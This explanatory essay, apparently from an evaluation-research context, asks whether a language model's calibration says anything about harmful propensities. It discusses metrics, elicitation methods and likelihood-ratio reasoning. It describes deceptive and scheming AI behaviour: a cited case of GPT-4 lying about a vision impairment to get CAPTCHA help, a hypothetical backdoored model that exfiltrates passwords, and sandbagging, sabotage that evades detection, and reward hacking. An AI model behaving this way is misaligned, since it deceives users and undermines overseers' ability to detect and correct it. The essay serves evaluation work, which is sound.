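# Does a language model's calibration tell evaluators anything about its harmful propensities?

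## What calibration, honesty and propensity each measure

Evaluators from the company that built a large language model, government institutes and independent research groups test each new model. They study what it can do and how it tends to behave. In studying its behavior, they look above all for harmful propensities, meaning tendencies to deceive, sabotage, underperform on purpose or help with misuse when it could do otherwise.

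A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If tests show that a new model is well calibrated, should that change an evaluator's estimate of how it will behave?

Calibration, honesty and propensity are different quantities. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy against an answer key. Honesty is how well a model's statements match what its own assessment supports, whether or not that assessment is accurate. A propensity is a tendency to take one course of action when several are open, which an answer key for trivia questions doesn't record. Inferring that a model is honest because it admits doubt when it should, or that it is safe because it is honest, therefore substitutes one quantity for another.

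### Scoring a set of confidences

Measuring calibration requires a confidence and a right-or-wrong verdict for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) write in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most benchmarks already supply what is needed. Yet they found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey. Evaluators will often have to measure calibration themselves.

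Three scores are in common use. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

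$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size.

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr\bigl(s(x^{+})>s(x^{-})\bigr)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For ECE and the Brier score, lower is better.

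Here are ten invented answers from one model, six of them right, with three different ways of attaching confidence to them.

| Answer | Verdict | Flat | Graded | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | wrong | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 7 | right | 60% | 40% | 95% |
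| 8 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| **Brier** | | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

In the flat column, all ten answers fall into one bin. Average confidence is 60% and six of the ten answers are right, so the gap and the ECE are both zero and the model is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, which means the model's confidence is useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

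The graded column is also calibrated (four of five right at 80%, two of five at 40%), but its confidence levels partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

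The inflated column has an ECE of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37, which is very poor. But it is also the only column that would let someone pick out every wrong answer, by distrusting any answer given with less than 90% confidence.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use a constant predictor like the flat column to argue that calibration is not sufficient as the only criterion. They add that calibration is a property of a model on a particular set of questions. In the table, for example, if answers 1 to 5 were about history and answers 6 to 10 about chemistry, the flat confidences would be 20 points too low on history and 20 points too high on chemistry, and the two errors would cancel in the total.

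Giving every answer the same confidence is less likely to earn a good Brier score, because only the true frequencies minimise it, and the graded column scores better than the flat one. But the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so a middling score doesn't show which of the two is poor. Reporting ECE and AUROC side by side is more informative.

### Where the confidence comes from

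So far we have taken the confidence as given. In practice, an evaluator has to get it from the model, and can do so in several ways.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a token probability for the whole answer. An evaluator can calculate this without asking the model how confident it is, but needs access to the model's probabilities. The token probability also applies to a particular wording, while evaluators would like a probability for the claim. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" each get only part of the probability, even though they are the same answer.

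*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) responded to that flaw by introducing verbalized confidence, a number or phrase that the model writes out, such as "61%" or "medium". The researchers measured how often GPT-3 succeeded on each type of addition and subtraction problem, then trained it to state that success rate next to its answers. They tested it on unfamiliar questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 on these questions, against 0.374 for its token probabilities (lower is better). On multiplication and division, the token probabilities did better, scoring 0.104 against 0.155.

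Two months later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) added two more confidence signals. For P(True), the model proposes an answer and then judges whether it is true or false; its confidence is the probability it gives to "True". For P(IK), short for "I know", the model estimates its chance of success from the question alone, before anyone has proposed an answer. This in-advance confidence needed extra training. The models predicted P(IK) well on the kinds of question they had trained on but were poorly calibrated on new kinds. Kadavath and colleagues also noted that such a model might be learning how hard a question is in general instead of whether it can itself answer. They found that models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than another model's, which suggests at least a little self-knowledge.

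By 2023 the models in wide use were chat assistants. Developers had trained them further on human ratings, which tends to worsen the calibration of token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated when asked was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often cutting the expected calibration error (ECE) by half.

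More recent work often uses a behavioural signal as well, asking the model the same question many times and counting how often its answers agree.

### How much the method matters

Measurement studies from 2026 make it hard to treat calibration as a fixed trait of a model. Matta and colleagues tested one reasoning model from the Qwen family on 1,500 short factual questions and measured its confidence in three ways. Their root-mean-square calibration error, which gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, was 0.778 for verbalized confidence, 0.700 for a P(True) method and 0.251 for agreement among 16 sampled answers. The AUROCs were 0.559, 0.596 and 0.825. Depending on the method, the model's confidence was either little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones or fairly good at it.

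The method used to elicit confidence can also change which model appears better calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, had six open models rate every option of multiple-choice exam questions. In the models' normal chat setting, Qwen3 30B is better calibrated than Gemma 3 27B under P(True), with an ECE of 0.19 against 0.32. When the models instead give a verbal label from "very low" to "very high", Gemma is better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.46 against Qwen's 0.57.

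The same study placed an identical answer on either the model's side of the conversation or the user's. On average, confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for verbal labels.

The scale on which a model is asked to state its confidence also affects the results. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that models asked for a number from 0 to 100 use very few of the numbers. In each of six models, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers slightly better in every model. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found that verbalized confidence was less robust when they reworded the request for confidence or changed its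 scale (0.913 on their robustness measure) than when they reworded the request for an answer (0.986).

Token probabilities are no safer a measure of confidence than stated confidence, even though no one has to phrase a request for them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer, its stated confidence and its verdict fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read off its token probability. The average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change moved the gap in expected calibration error (ECE) between stated and token confidence by an average of 0.287, compared with an average gap of 0.304. In 8 of the 20, it reversed which signal was better calibrated.

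"ECE" can also refer to different calculations. Some use the raw probability of the chosen answer letter, while others first rescale the probabilities so that those of the valid letters sum to one. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed both for small open models, and the results differed by 0.149 on average. In the worst case, one definition gave 0.891 and the other 0.066. Calibration also varied with test difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option test, the models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, while on easier tests it was often at least as well calibrated as their token probabilities.

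Much of this evidence comes from small open models, so it is not a reliable guide to frontier models. GPT-5.2, the best of the six models Dai and Wang tested, had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.88 on the ordinary 0–100 scale, which makes its confidence scores a useful signal. Still, a claim that a model is well calibrated means little unless it comes with the questions, the type of confidence, the exact prompt and the formula.

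A decent calibration score does not establish that a model has a coherent assessment to report honestly. If a model's confidences were reports of settled beliefs, they should obey elementary logic. Answering a two-step question correctly requires getting the second step right, so confidence in the full answer should never exceed confidence in the second step once the first is given. Matta and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among samples, the best calibrated of their three signals, and found that it violated this rule on 31% of such questions. The fault could lie in the beliefs or in sampling as a way of measuring them.

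### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a subject can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. One model may be able to write a persuasive lie but almost never do so, while another may lie readily but unconvincingly.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn this into mathematics. They begin with item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, where the chance of success on a task rises with ability $\theta$ and falls with difficulty $b$:

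$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\bigl(a(\theta-b)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The parameter $a$ sets how sharply success rises around the point where ability equals difficulty. More ability never hurts. With propensities it can. Offer a model a choice between 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a 50% chance and 500 dollars with a 1% chance. The middle option pays most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5). A reckless model takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the sure thing, and both fail. So each task gets an "ideal band" running from a lower limit $b_l$ to an upper limit $b_u$, and success requires a propensity $\theta$ inside it:

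$$P(\text{success})=A\,\sigma\bigl(a(\theta-b_l)\bigr)\,\sigma\bigl(a(b_u-\theta)\bigr)$$

The first factor falls towards zero when the model has too little of the tendency, and the second does so when it has too much. $A$ rescales the curve so that its peak is 1. The full version also steepens the slope for narrow bands. Letting $b_u$ go to infinity removes the upper limit and gives the ordinary capability formula. For a tendency such as sabotage, one would presumably remove the lower limit instead, because no level of sabotage is too low.

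To estimate a model's $\theta$, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions per propensity, keeping them easy so that failures would reflect tendency rather than lack of skill. They had GPT-4.1 annotate the ideal band of each question, then found the $\theta$ that best fitted the model's pattern of successes. They did this for twelve models and four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on things one does not know about) and a deliberately artificial preference for red over blue.

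Calibration and propensity are easily confused here, because ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge, sounds much like poor calibration. But calibration is about whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, while ultracrepidarianism is about whether it answers at all, so a model can have one problem without the other. Suppose a model answers every question and marks its wild guesses "20%". If one in five of those guesses is right, the model is perfectly calibrated, even though it answers questions it knows little about. Another model might decline every question it finds doubtful but overstate its confidence in the answers it does give.

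The twelve models' baseline scores for ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions beyond one's knowledge, ranged from −0.71 to 0.64 on a scale from −3 (too reserved) to +3 (too forward). System prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, shifted these scores reliably. In eleven of the twelve models, the level requested correlated with the level measured at 0.89 or higher. A propensity score therefore depends on its setting about as much as a calibration score does.

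Knowing about propensities helps slightly in predicting what a model will do. On 360 reading questions, half of them unanswerable from the passage, a statistical predictor of success given only the capabilities each question demands had an average AUROC of 0.673 for neutrally prompted models. Adding each question's demands on ultracrepidarianism raised this to 0.689. On benchmarks the predictor had not trained on, adding three propensities raised AUROC by 0.019. These were tests of question answering, where propensities would not be expected to matter most.

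Romero and colleagues extend the approach to 28 propensities and place ultracrepidarianism in a cluster they call "Influence", next to narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. They based the grouping on theories about how people seek influence over one another. The release consists of rubrics and test questions, with no measurements of whether these tendencies are correlated in AI systems, so the grouping is not evidence that a model which bluffs about its knowledge is also likely to manipulate people.

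### Four ways to be wrong

A model can produce the same sentence whether it is bluffing, mistaken or lying. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety, when it does not. A slightly extended version of this example separates four cases.

The simplest kind of false claim is a mistake. The model lacks good information and makes a plausible but false claim with 60% confidence. If six in ten of its claims at that confidence level are true, the model is wrong about this claim but still calibrated at that level.

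A model that states 95% confidence in claims of a kind it gets right 60% of the time is overconfident. It misjudges its own reliability, but it may still be reporting its assessment faithfully.

Suppose a model has seen mixed or negative evidence about a supplement but, because training rewarded agreement, agrees with a user that the supplement works. The model is being dishonest, even if the supplement turns out to work, because its own assessment doesn't support what it says. The MASK benchmark therefore scores honesty separately from accuracy.

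The last case is strategic deception. The model has an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, and makes the claim because a user who believes it will stay. Shi and colleagues apply this label only with evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the listener as a way to advance it, and chooses its output on that basis. One documented instance they list is GPT-4 claiming a vision impairment to get a person's help with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out.

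They count any output that systematically creates false beliefs as deception, and call it "behavioral" when it is only a side effect of training, so an invented citation counts as deception. In the narrower and more common sense, deception means misleading someone to achieve a goal, which matches the "strategic" end of their scale. Scheming, the far end of the range in their title, means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the developers or users, often using deception to avoid detection.

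They also sort deception by what the model misrepresents, and one of their seven categories is the model's own beliefs and uncertainty. Of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed, 13 touch on this category, mostly by testing calibration, flattery or willingness to decline a question. In this category, calibration tests and deception tests examine the same statements. A model may claim certainty because it misjudges what it knows, or because sounding certain is more persuasive. An ECE of 0.37 could result from either. Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the answers, such as whether the claimed certainty changes when the incentives do, or what the model's written reasoning contains.

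## What a calibration score can and cannot imply in principle

### Two models with identical scores

Take a language model, A, and record its answers and stated confidence on 1,000 trivia questions. Now build a second model, B, that behaves exactly like A unless its prompt contains the password to a live payment system. When it does, B copies the password to an outside server. None of the trivia questions contains such a password, so A and B give the same answers with the same confidence, and their ECE, Brier score and AUROC are identical. (If the models answer with some randomness, their scores have the same distribution.)

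A cleverer formula wouldn't separate them. Any calibration score is a function of the pairs of confidence $p_i$ and correctness $y_i$:

$$\text{score}=f\bigl((p_1,y_1),\ldots,(p_N,y_N)\bigr)$$

Two models that produce the same pairs get the same score, whatever else they do.

Including passwords in a calibration test isn't enough for the score to show whether a model steals them. Suppose evaluators ask models A and B to repair bugs in payment software that contains a password, and to state their confidence in each repair. Both models state 90% every time, and nine in ten of each model's repairs work, but B also steals the password every time. A reviewer could find the theft in the logs, but the calibration score uses only the stated confidence and whether each repair worked, so both models get the same score.

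Calibration can also change while conduct stays the same. Let C be a copy of B with a program that replaces every stated confidence with 95%. If C gets 60% of the trivia questions right, its ECE is 0.35, but it still steals exactly as often as B does.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a general version of the first half of this argument. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be two hypotheses about how a model behaves across all situations. A test can't distinguish them if they give the same probability to every set of observations $D$ that the test could yield:

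$$P_{\theta}(D)=P_{\theta'}(D)\quad\text{for all } D$$

The paper is mostly about evaluation awareness, where a model detects cues that it is being tested and adjusts its behavior. B doesn't need that ability, because the trivia test never presents the condition that triggers its behavior. Santos-Grueiro adds that behavioral tests are still informative, since they can expose failures and bound behavior under the conditions they cover. That defence works better for tests of conduct than for calibration tests, which don't score conduct even when it occurs during the test.

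Some researchers nevertheless define honesty in terms of calibration. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes evaluating honesty by checking whether a model's confidence matches its actual ability, which is typically measured by whether its answers are correct. By that standard, A and B are equally honest.

The pair shows only that a well-calibrated harmful model is possible, not that such models are common. Calibration could still help predict harmful propensities, just as smoking is a good predictor of early death even though some heavy smokers live to 95.

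### How far a good score should move an estimate

Whether good calibration is evidence of safety depends on how often it turns up in harmful models compared with benign ones. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(\text{good calibration}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{good calibration}\mid\text{benign})}$$

Doctors also use likelihood ratios to interpret diagnostic tests. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* explains that a ratio of 1 means the test is uninformative. By Bayes's theorem, the new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio.

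Here is a case with invented numbers, treating harmfulness as a yes-or-no property for simplicity. An evaluator thinks that 10% of models like the one on the bench have some harmful propensity. Good calibration appears in 55% of harmful models and 60% of benign ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are harmful and 55 of those are well calibrated, while 540 of the 900 benign ones are. So a well-calibrated model has a 55 in 595 chance of being harmful, or about 9.2%. In odds form:

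$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.55}{0.60}\approx 0.102,\qquad \frac{0.102}{1.102}\approx 9.2\%$$

A bad calibration result would have raised the estimate to 11.1%. A release decision is very unlikely to depend on whether the estimate is 9.2%, 10% or 11.1%.

The next table keeps the benign share at 60% and varies how many harmful models are well calibrated.

| Harmful models with good calibration | Likelihood ratio of a good result | Chance of harm after a good result | Chance of harm after a poor result |
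|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.25 | 12.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 1.00 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 55% | 0.92 | 9.2% | 11.1% |
| 30% | 0.50 | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| 12% | 0.20 | 2.2% | 19.6% |
| 6% | 0.10 | 1.1% | 20.7% |

Medical researchers have rough labels for the sizes of these ratios. According to *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, a ratio between 0.5 and 1 is a minimal decrease in the likelihood of disease, 0.2 to 0.5 a small one, 0.1 to 0.2 a moderate one, and anything below 0.1 a large and often conclusive one. Lowering the probability that a model is harmful from 10% to 1% takes a ratio of 1/11. If 60% of benign models are well calibrated, only about 5.5% of harmful ones could be. Harmful models would have to be much worse calibrated than benign ones, and there is no obvious reason why they should be. In the top row, harmful models are the better calibrated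 ones, so a good score slightly raises the probability that a model is harmful.

An evaluator cannot combine many weak calibration results as if they were independent. Twenty-eight independent tests, each with a ratio of 0.92, would be about as informative as one test with a ratio of 1/11. But calibration on history questions and on chemistry questions comes from the same model and the same training, so the results are far from independent, and Model B would pass all 28 tests if Model A did.

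Nobody knows the real ratio, either. Estimating it requires a collection of models already known to be harmful or benign. An evaluator would need roughly 1,500 models of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 55% against 60% at the usual 5% significance level. The ratio presumably also varies with the type of harm and with how the evaluator measures confidence.

### When an honest report is the best report

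There is a more hopeful line of thought. Some ways of scoring forecasts make honesty the best policy, so perhaps a model that does well under them has learned to report what it believes. Whether this follows depends on what else the model could gain by its report. (For a language model, "gain" can mean whatever its training rewarded.)

Some scoring rules lack this property. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a rule that pays a forecaster an amount equal to the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes an event has probability $p$ and reports $q$, her expected payment is $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$. With a belief of 60%, she earns 0.52 on average by reporting 60% and 0.60 by reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

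Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the true belief. The Brier score is proper. A model that believes its answer is right with probability $p$ and reports $q$ expects a loss of $(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and of $q^2$ with probability $1-p$:

$$E[\text{loss}]=p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when $q=p$, so the expected loss is smallest when the report equals the belief. With a belief of 60%, the expected loss is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.40 for a report of 100%.

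Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) build this into training in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss. They prove that a model maximizes this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and the true chance that it is right. On questions that require combining several facts, a model trained this way had an ECE of 0.03, against 0.37 for one rewarded only for correctness. The two models were about equally accurate.

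Now add a side reward of $k$ for each unit of stated confidence. Raters who prefer answers that sound sure would supply one. The expected reward is then

$$R(q)=-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)+kq$$

Setting the derivative $-2(q-p)+k$ to zero gives

$$q=p+\frac{k}{2}$$

or 1 if that is smaller. With a belief of 0.6 and $k=0.2$, the best report is 0.7. The ten extra points of confidence cost 0.01 in Brier loss and bring in 0.02 of side reward.

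If the side reward shaped every answer this way, a calibration test would reveal it, because confidence would always be 10 points too high. If it affected only 50 questions out of 1,000, it would add 0.005 to the ECE of an otherwise calibrated model, which is too little for anyone to notice. If it applied only outside the test, it would add nothing. Proper scoring therefore ensures honest reports only when nothing else depends on the answer, which is nearly true of trivia questions but not of a question like "did you disable the monitoring?"

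The effect of a forecaster's stake depends on what kind of stake it is. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) consider experts who have a stake in the event they forecast, such as a farmer forecasting rain. If the farmer's utility is linear in money, the stake doesn't distort the forecast, because the crop is worth the same whatever the farmer reports. With nonlinear utility, the stake can make the reported probability differ from the farmer's belief.

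A forecaster with a stake in how others use the report may misreport even in the linear case. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely enough to justify renting a banquet hall. The weather forecaster gets a small kickback from the hall's owner if the mayor rents it. Suppose the mayor's threshold is a 50% chance of rain and the forecaster believes the chance is 45%. Reporting just over 50% raises the forecaster's expected Brier loss by only 0.0025, so even a tiny kickback makes the lie worthwhile. If the forecaster believed 10%, the same report would raise the expected loss by 0.16. Misreports will therefore tend to occur when the forecaster's belief is near the threshold, where they do limited damage because the mayor is nearly indifferent between the two venues.

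Boutilier proposes deducting the value of the kickback from the forecaster's pay, which restores honesty if the mayor knows that value. If the mayor knows each of the forecaster's stakes only to within a range of width $\delta$, the forecaster can gain at most $2\delta$ by lying. This remedy is nearly circular for an evaluator of language models, because it requires knowing what the model stands to gain from misleading people, which is much of what the evaluator is trying to find out.

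A forecaster with a stake can also be vague while staying perfectly calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) gives an example with ten days of weather, five of them rainy. The truthful forecaster says 80% on five days, four of which are rainy, and 20% on the other five, one of which is rainy. A vaguer forecaster says 60% on five days, three of which are rainy, and 40% on the other five, two of which are rainy. Both are perfectly calibrated. Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run and for a broad class of processes, an informed forecaster who stays calibrated can make her forecasts vaguer but cannot change their average.

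So calibration rules out steady exaggeration by a self-interested reporter, but it doesn't rule out withholding information. The Brier scores in this example differ (0.16 for the truthful forecasts and 0.24 for the vague ones), but an evaluator who sees only the 0.24 can't tell whether the forecaster is withholding information or knows less.

Jain and Perchet also cite a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster can pass a calibration test while knowing nothing about the process that generates the outcomes. That result matters less here because the forecaster has to see past outcomes and adjust to them, and a model taking an ordinary question test doesn't see which of its answers were right.

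### Five ways a link could still exist

A statistical link between calibration and harmful propensities could still arise in at least five ways, each requiring different evidence.

People who hope that calibration is a sign of safety usually think that both could come from a disposition to honesty. Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally and won't misrepresent it. Such a model could even tell people about a malign internal state. The same habit of faithful reporting might produce both "I'm 60% sure" and "I disabled the monitoring". Lin and colleagues also note that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs, though they think this unlikely for a model that is well calibrated on diverse questions. However, their own questions were all arithmetic, and none gave the model anything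 to gain by lying. The best support for a link between calibration and honesty would be an experiment in which training a model only to state its confidence faithfully also made it lie less when it could gain by lying. Evidence against the link would include models that keep their confidence accurate while deceiving people for gain, and backdoored models that report high belief in the false answers they were trained to give.

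Poor calibration and harmful propensities may also share a cause in training. Damani and colleagues note that rewarding only correctness gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sure answer, and an admission of ignorance the same reward as a wrong answer, so it encourages overconfident guessing. A reward that checks only the result may also encourage reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. Overconfidence and reward hacking would then be correlated across models without either causing the other. If so, changing the reward should change both, while adjusting a model's stated confidence after training should leave its behavior unchanged. But once developers train for calibration directly, as Damani and colleagues did, evaluators can no longer infer much about the rest of the training from a good calibration score.

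Self-knowledge could also make harmful plans work better, in which case good calibration is a warning. A model that can predict which acts of sabotage it would succeed at can skip the ones that would expose it, and a model that is sandbagging needs to know which questions it could have answered. Such self-knowledge would increase the damage a harmful propensity does without changing how likely the model is to have one. Suppose a good calibration score lowers the chance of a harmful propensity from 10% to 9.2%, but self-knowledge raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 30% to 40%. If every harmful model makes one attempt, the chance of a successful attack rises from 3.0% to 3.7%. Researchers could test this by giving equally capable models the same harmful goal and checking whether those that better predict their own success succeed more often or get caught less. If they do neither,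 there is much less reason for this concern.

A model might predict its own behavior as accurately as it answers factual questions, in which case evaluators could ask it how it would behave. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared models' reports of their own altruism with their choices. Grok 4 Fast chose altruistically 56% of the time and overstated its altruism by 33 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose altruistically 85% of the time and understated its altruism by 5 points. The three models with the most accurate self-reports also behaved more consistently across scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.14 in their altruism rates, compared with 0.28 for poorly calibrated models.

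"Calibration" there means agreement between self-report and behavior, not calibration on facts, and three models are a very small sample. For a trivia score to be useful in this way, models that are better calibrated on facts would also have to be better at predicting their own behavior, including when they behave badly. The score would not be useful in this way if studies found no such correlation, or found it only for harmless behavior. Even if the correlation holds, the evaluator learns about harm from the content of the forecast, since a model that correctly predicts it will sabotage one task in five is both well calibrated and dangerous.

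Finally, evaluators can estimate the probability of a harmful act directly, for example by calculating how likely a model is to produce the text that would carry it out. Calibration is then a property of the evaluator's forecast, not of the model's confidence about trivia. In principle, the forecast is easy to check with new runs. If the estimate is one harmful act in 10,000 runs, then 100,000 new runs should contain about ten. Eight or thirteen would support the estimate, and sixty would refute it. The new runs have to resemble the conditions the forecast is about, because agreement in the test environment would not guarantee agreement after release.

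### Whether there is a belief to report

A model can report its confidence honestly, or show self-knowledge, only if it has some assessment of its own for the stated confidence to match. Calibration on facts doesn't establish that it has one. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) distinguishes measuring a model's degrees of belief, or credences, from merely eliciting calibrated probabilities from it. The probabilities are enough for a developer who only wants useful warnings next to answers, but an evaluator of honesty also has to consider the credences.

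Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt the usual ways of measuring credences. A model's stated confidence is randomly sampled, so another run might have produced a different number. Counting how often repeated answers agree doesn't easily solve this problem, because the amount of agreement depends on sampling settings that the user chooses.

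Models' probabilities can also contradict one another. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures how much guaranteed profit a bettor could make from a model's stated probabilities. In one particularly incoherent case, the model's probability that a quantity lay between −1 and 1 was about three percentage points higher than the sum of its probabilities for −1 to 0 and 0 to 1. A bettor could guarantee a profit by buying bets on the two smaller ranges and selling a bet on the whole range. According to the paper, this kind of coherence is a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to a model's "true" beliefs.

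Confidence scores that look coherent offer little reassurance either. Matta and colleagues found logical violations on 31% of two-step questions when they measured confidence by agreement among samples, but on only 4.9% when they used stated confidence. They attribute the lower figure to the model stating near-certainty almost every time, which leaves little room for one confidence score to exceed another.

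One reply is that this requirement is too strict. Human beliefs don't obey the probability axioms either, yet attributing beliefs to people is still very useful. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a pragmatic standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behavior.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this standard on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they gave a model 16 prompts, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then used some of the responses to infer a single number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief,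 and used that number to predict the other responses.

For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Representing the inferred belief with two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the inferred belief, especially in the most capable models. Weaker models were much less predictable and more likely to be inconsistent, for example by calling an event 60% likely and then turning down a bet on it that was favorable at that probability.

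This is a decent answer to the objection for strong models, and it may explain part of the discrepancy with Matta and colleagues, whose main results come from a mid-sized open model. It can't explain all of it, because they found no clean relationship between size and most of their coherence measures across nine further models. It also leaves open how stable the beliefs are. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs shift as it reasons, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of humans or animals, partly because models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A belief inferred from a quiz may therefore not guide the model in a different setting. Smolin and Wilder's prompts also gave the models little reason to hide anything. In the werewolf games, for instance,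 the model always judged from the position of a player who was not the werewolf.

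## Comparisons across many models

An evaluator would need a calibration score and a measure of conduct for each of many models to estimate the likelihood ratio described above. Nobody seems to have compiled these data. But researchers have run calibration, lying and refusal tests on dozens of models at a time, and developers publish honesty and alignment results with each release. These results at least help evaluators work out what a correlation would mean if someone found one.

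### Calibration and general capability

Stronger models might be both better calibrated and better (or worse) behaved without the two being related, so it matters how closely each tracks capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured this for a few dozen language models, such as Llama-3 70B. Those models are now far behind the frontier, so the numbers are out of date. The title is the researchers' term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

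They first needed a single number for capability. They took each model's scores on twelve tests, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled each test to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the weighted sum of the tests along which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its value on that sum:

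$$\text{capabilities score}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12}B_{ij}\,w_j$$

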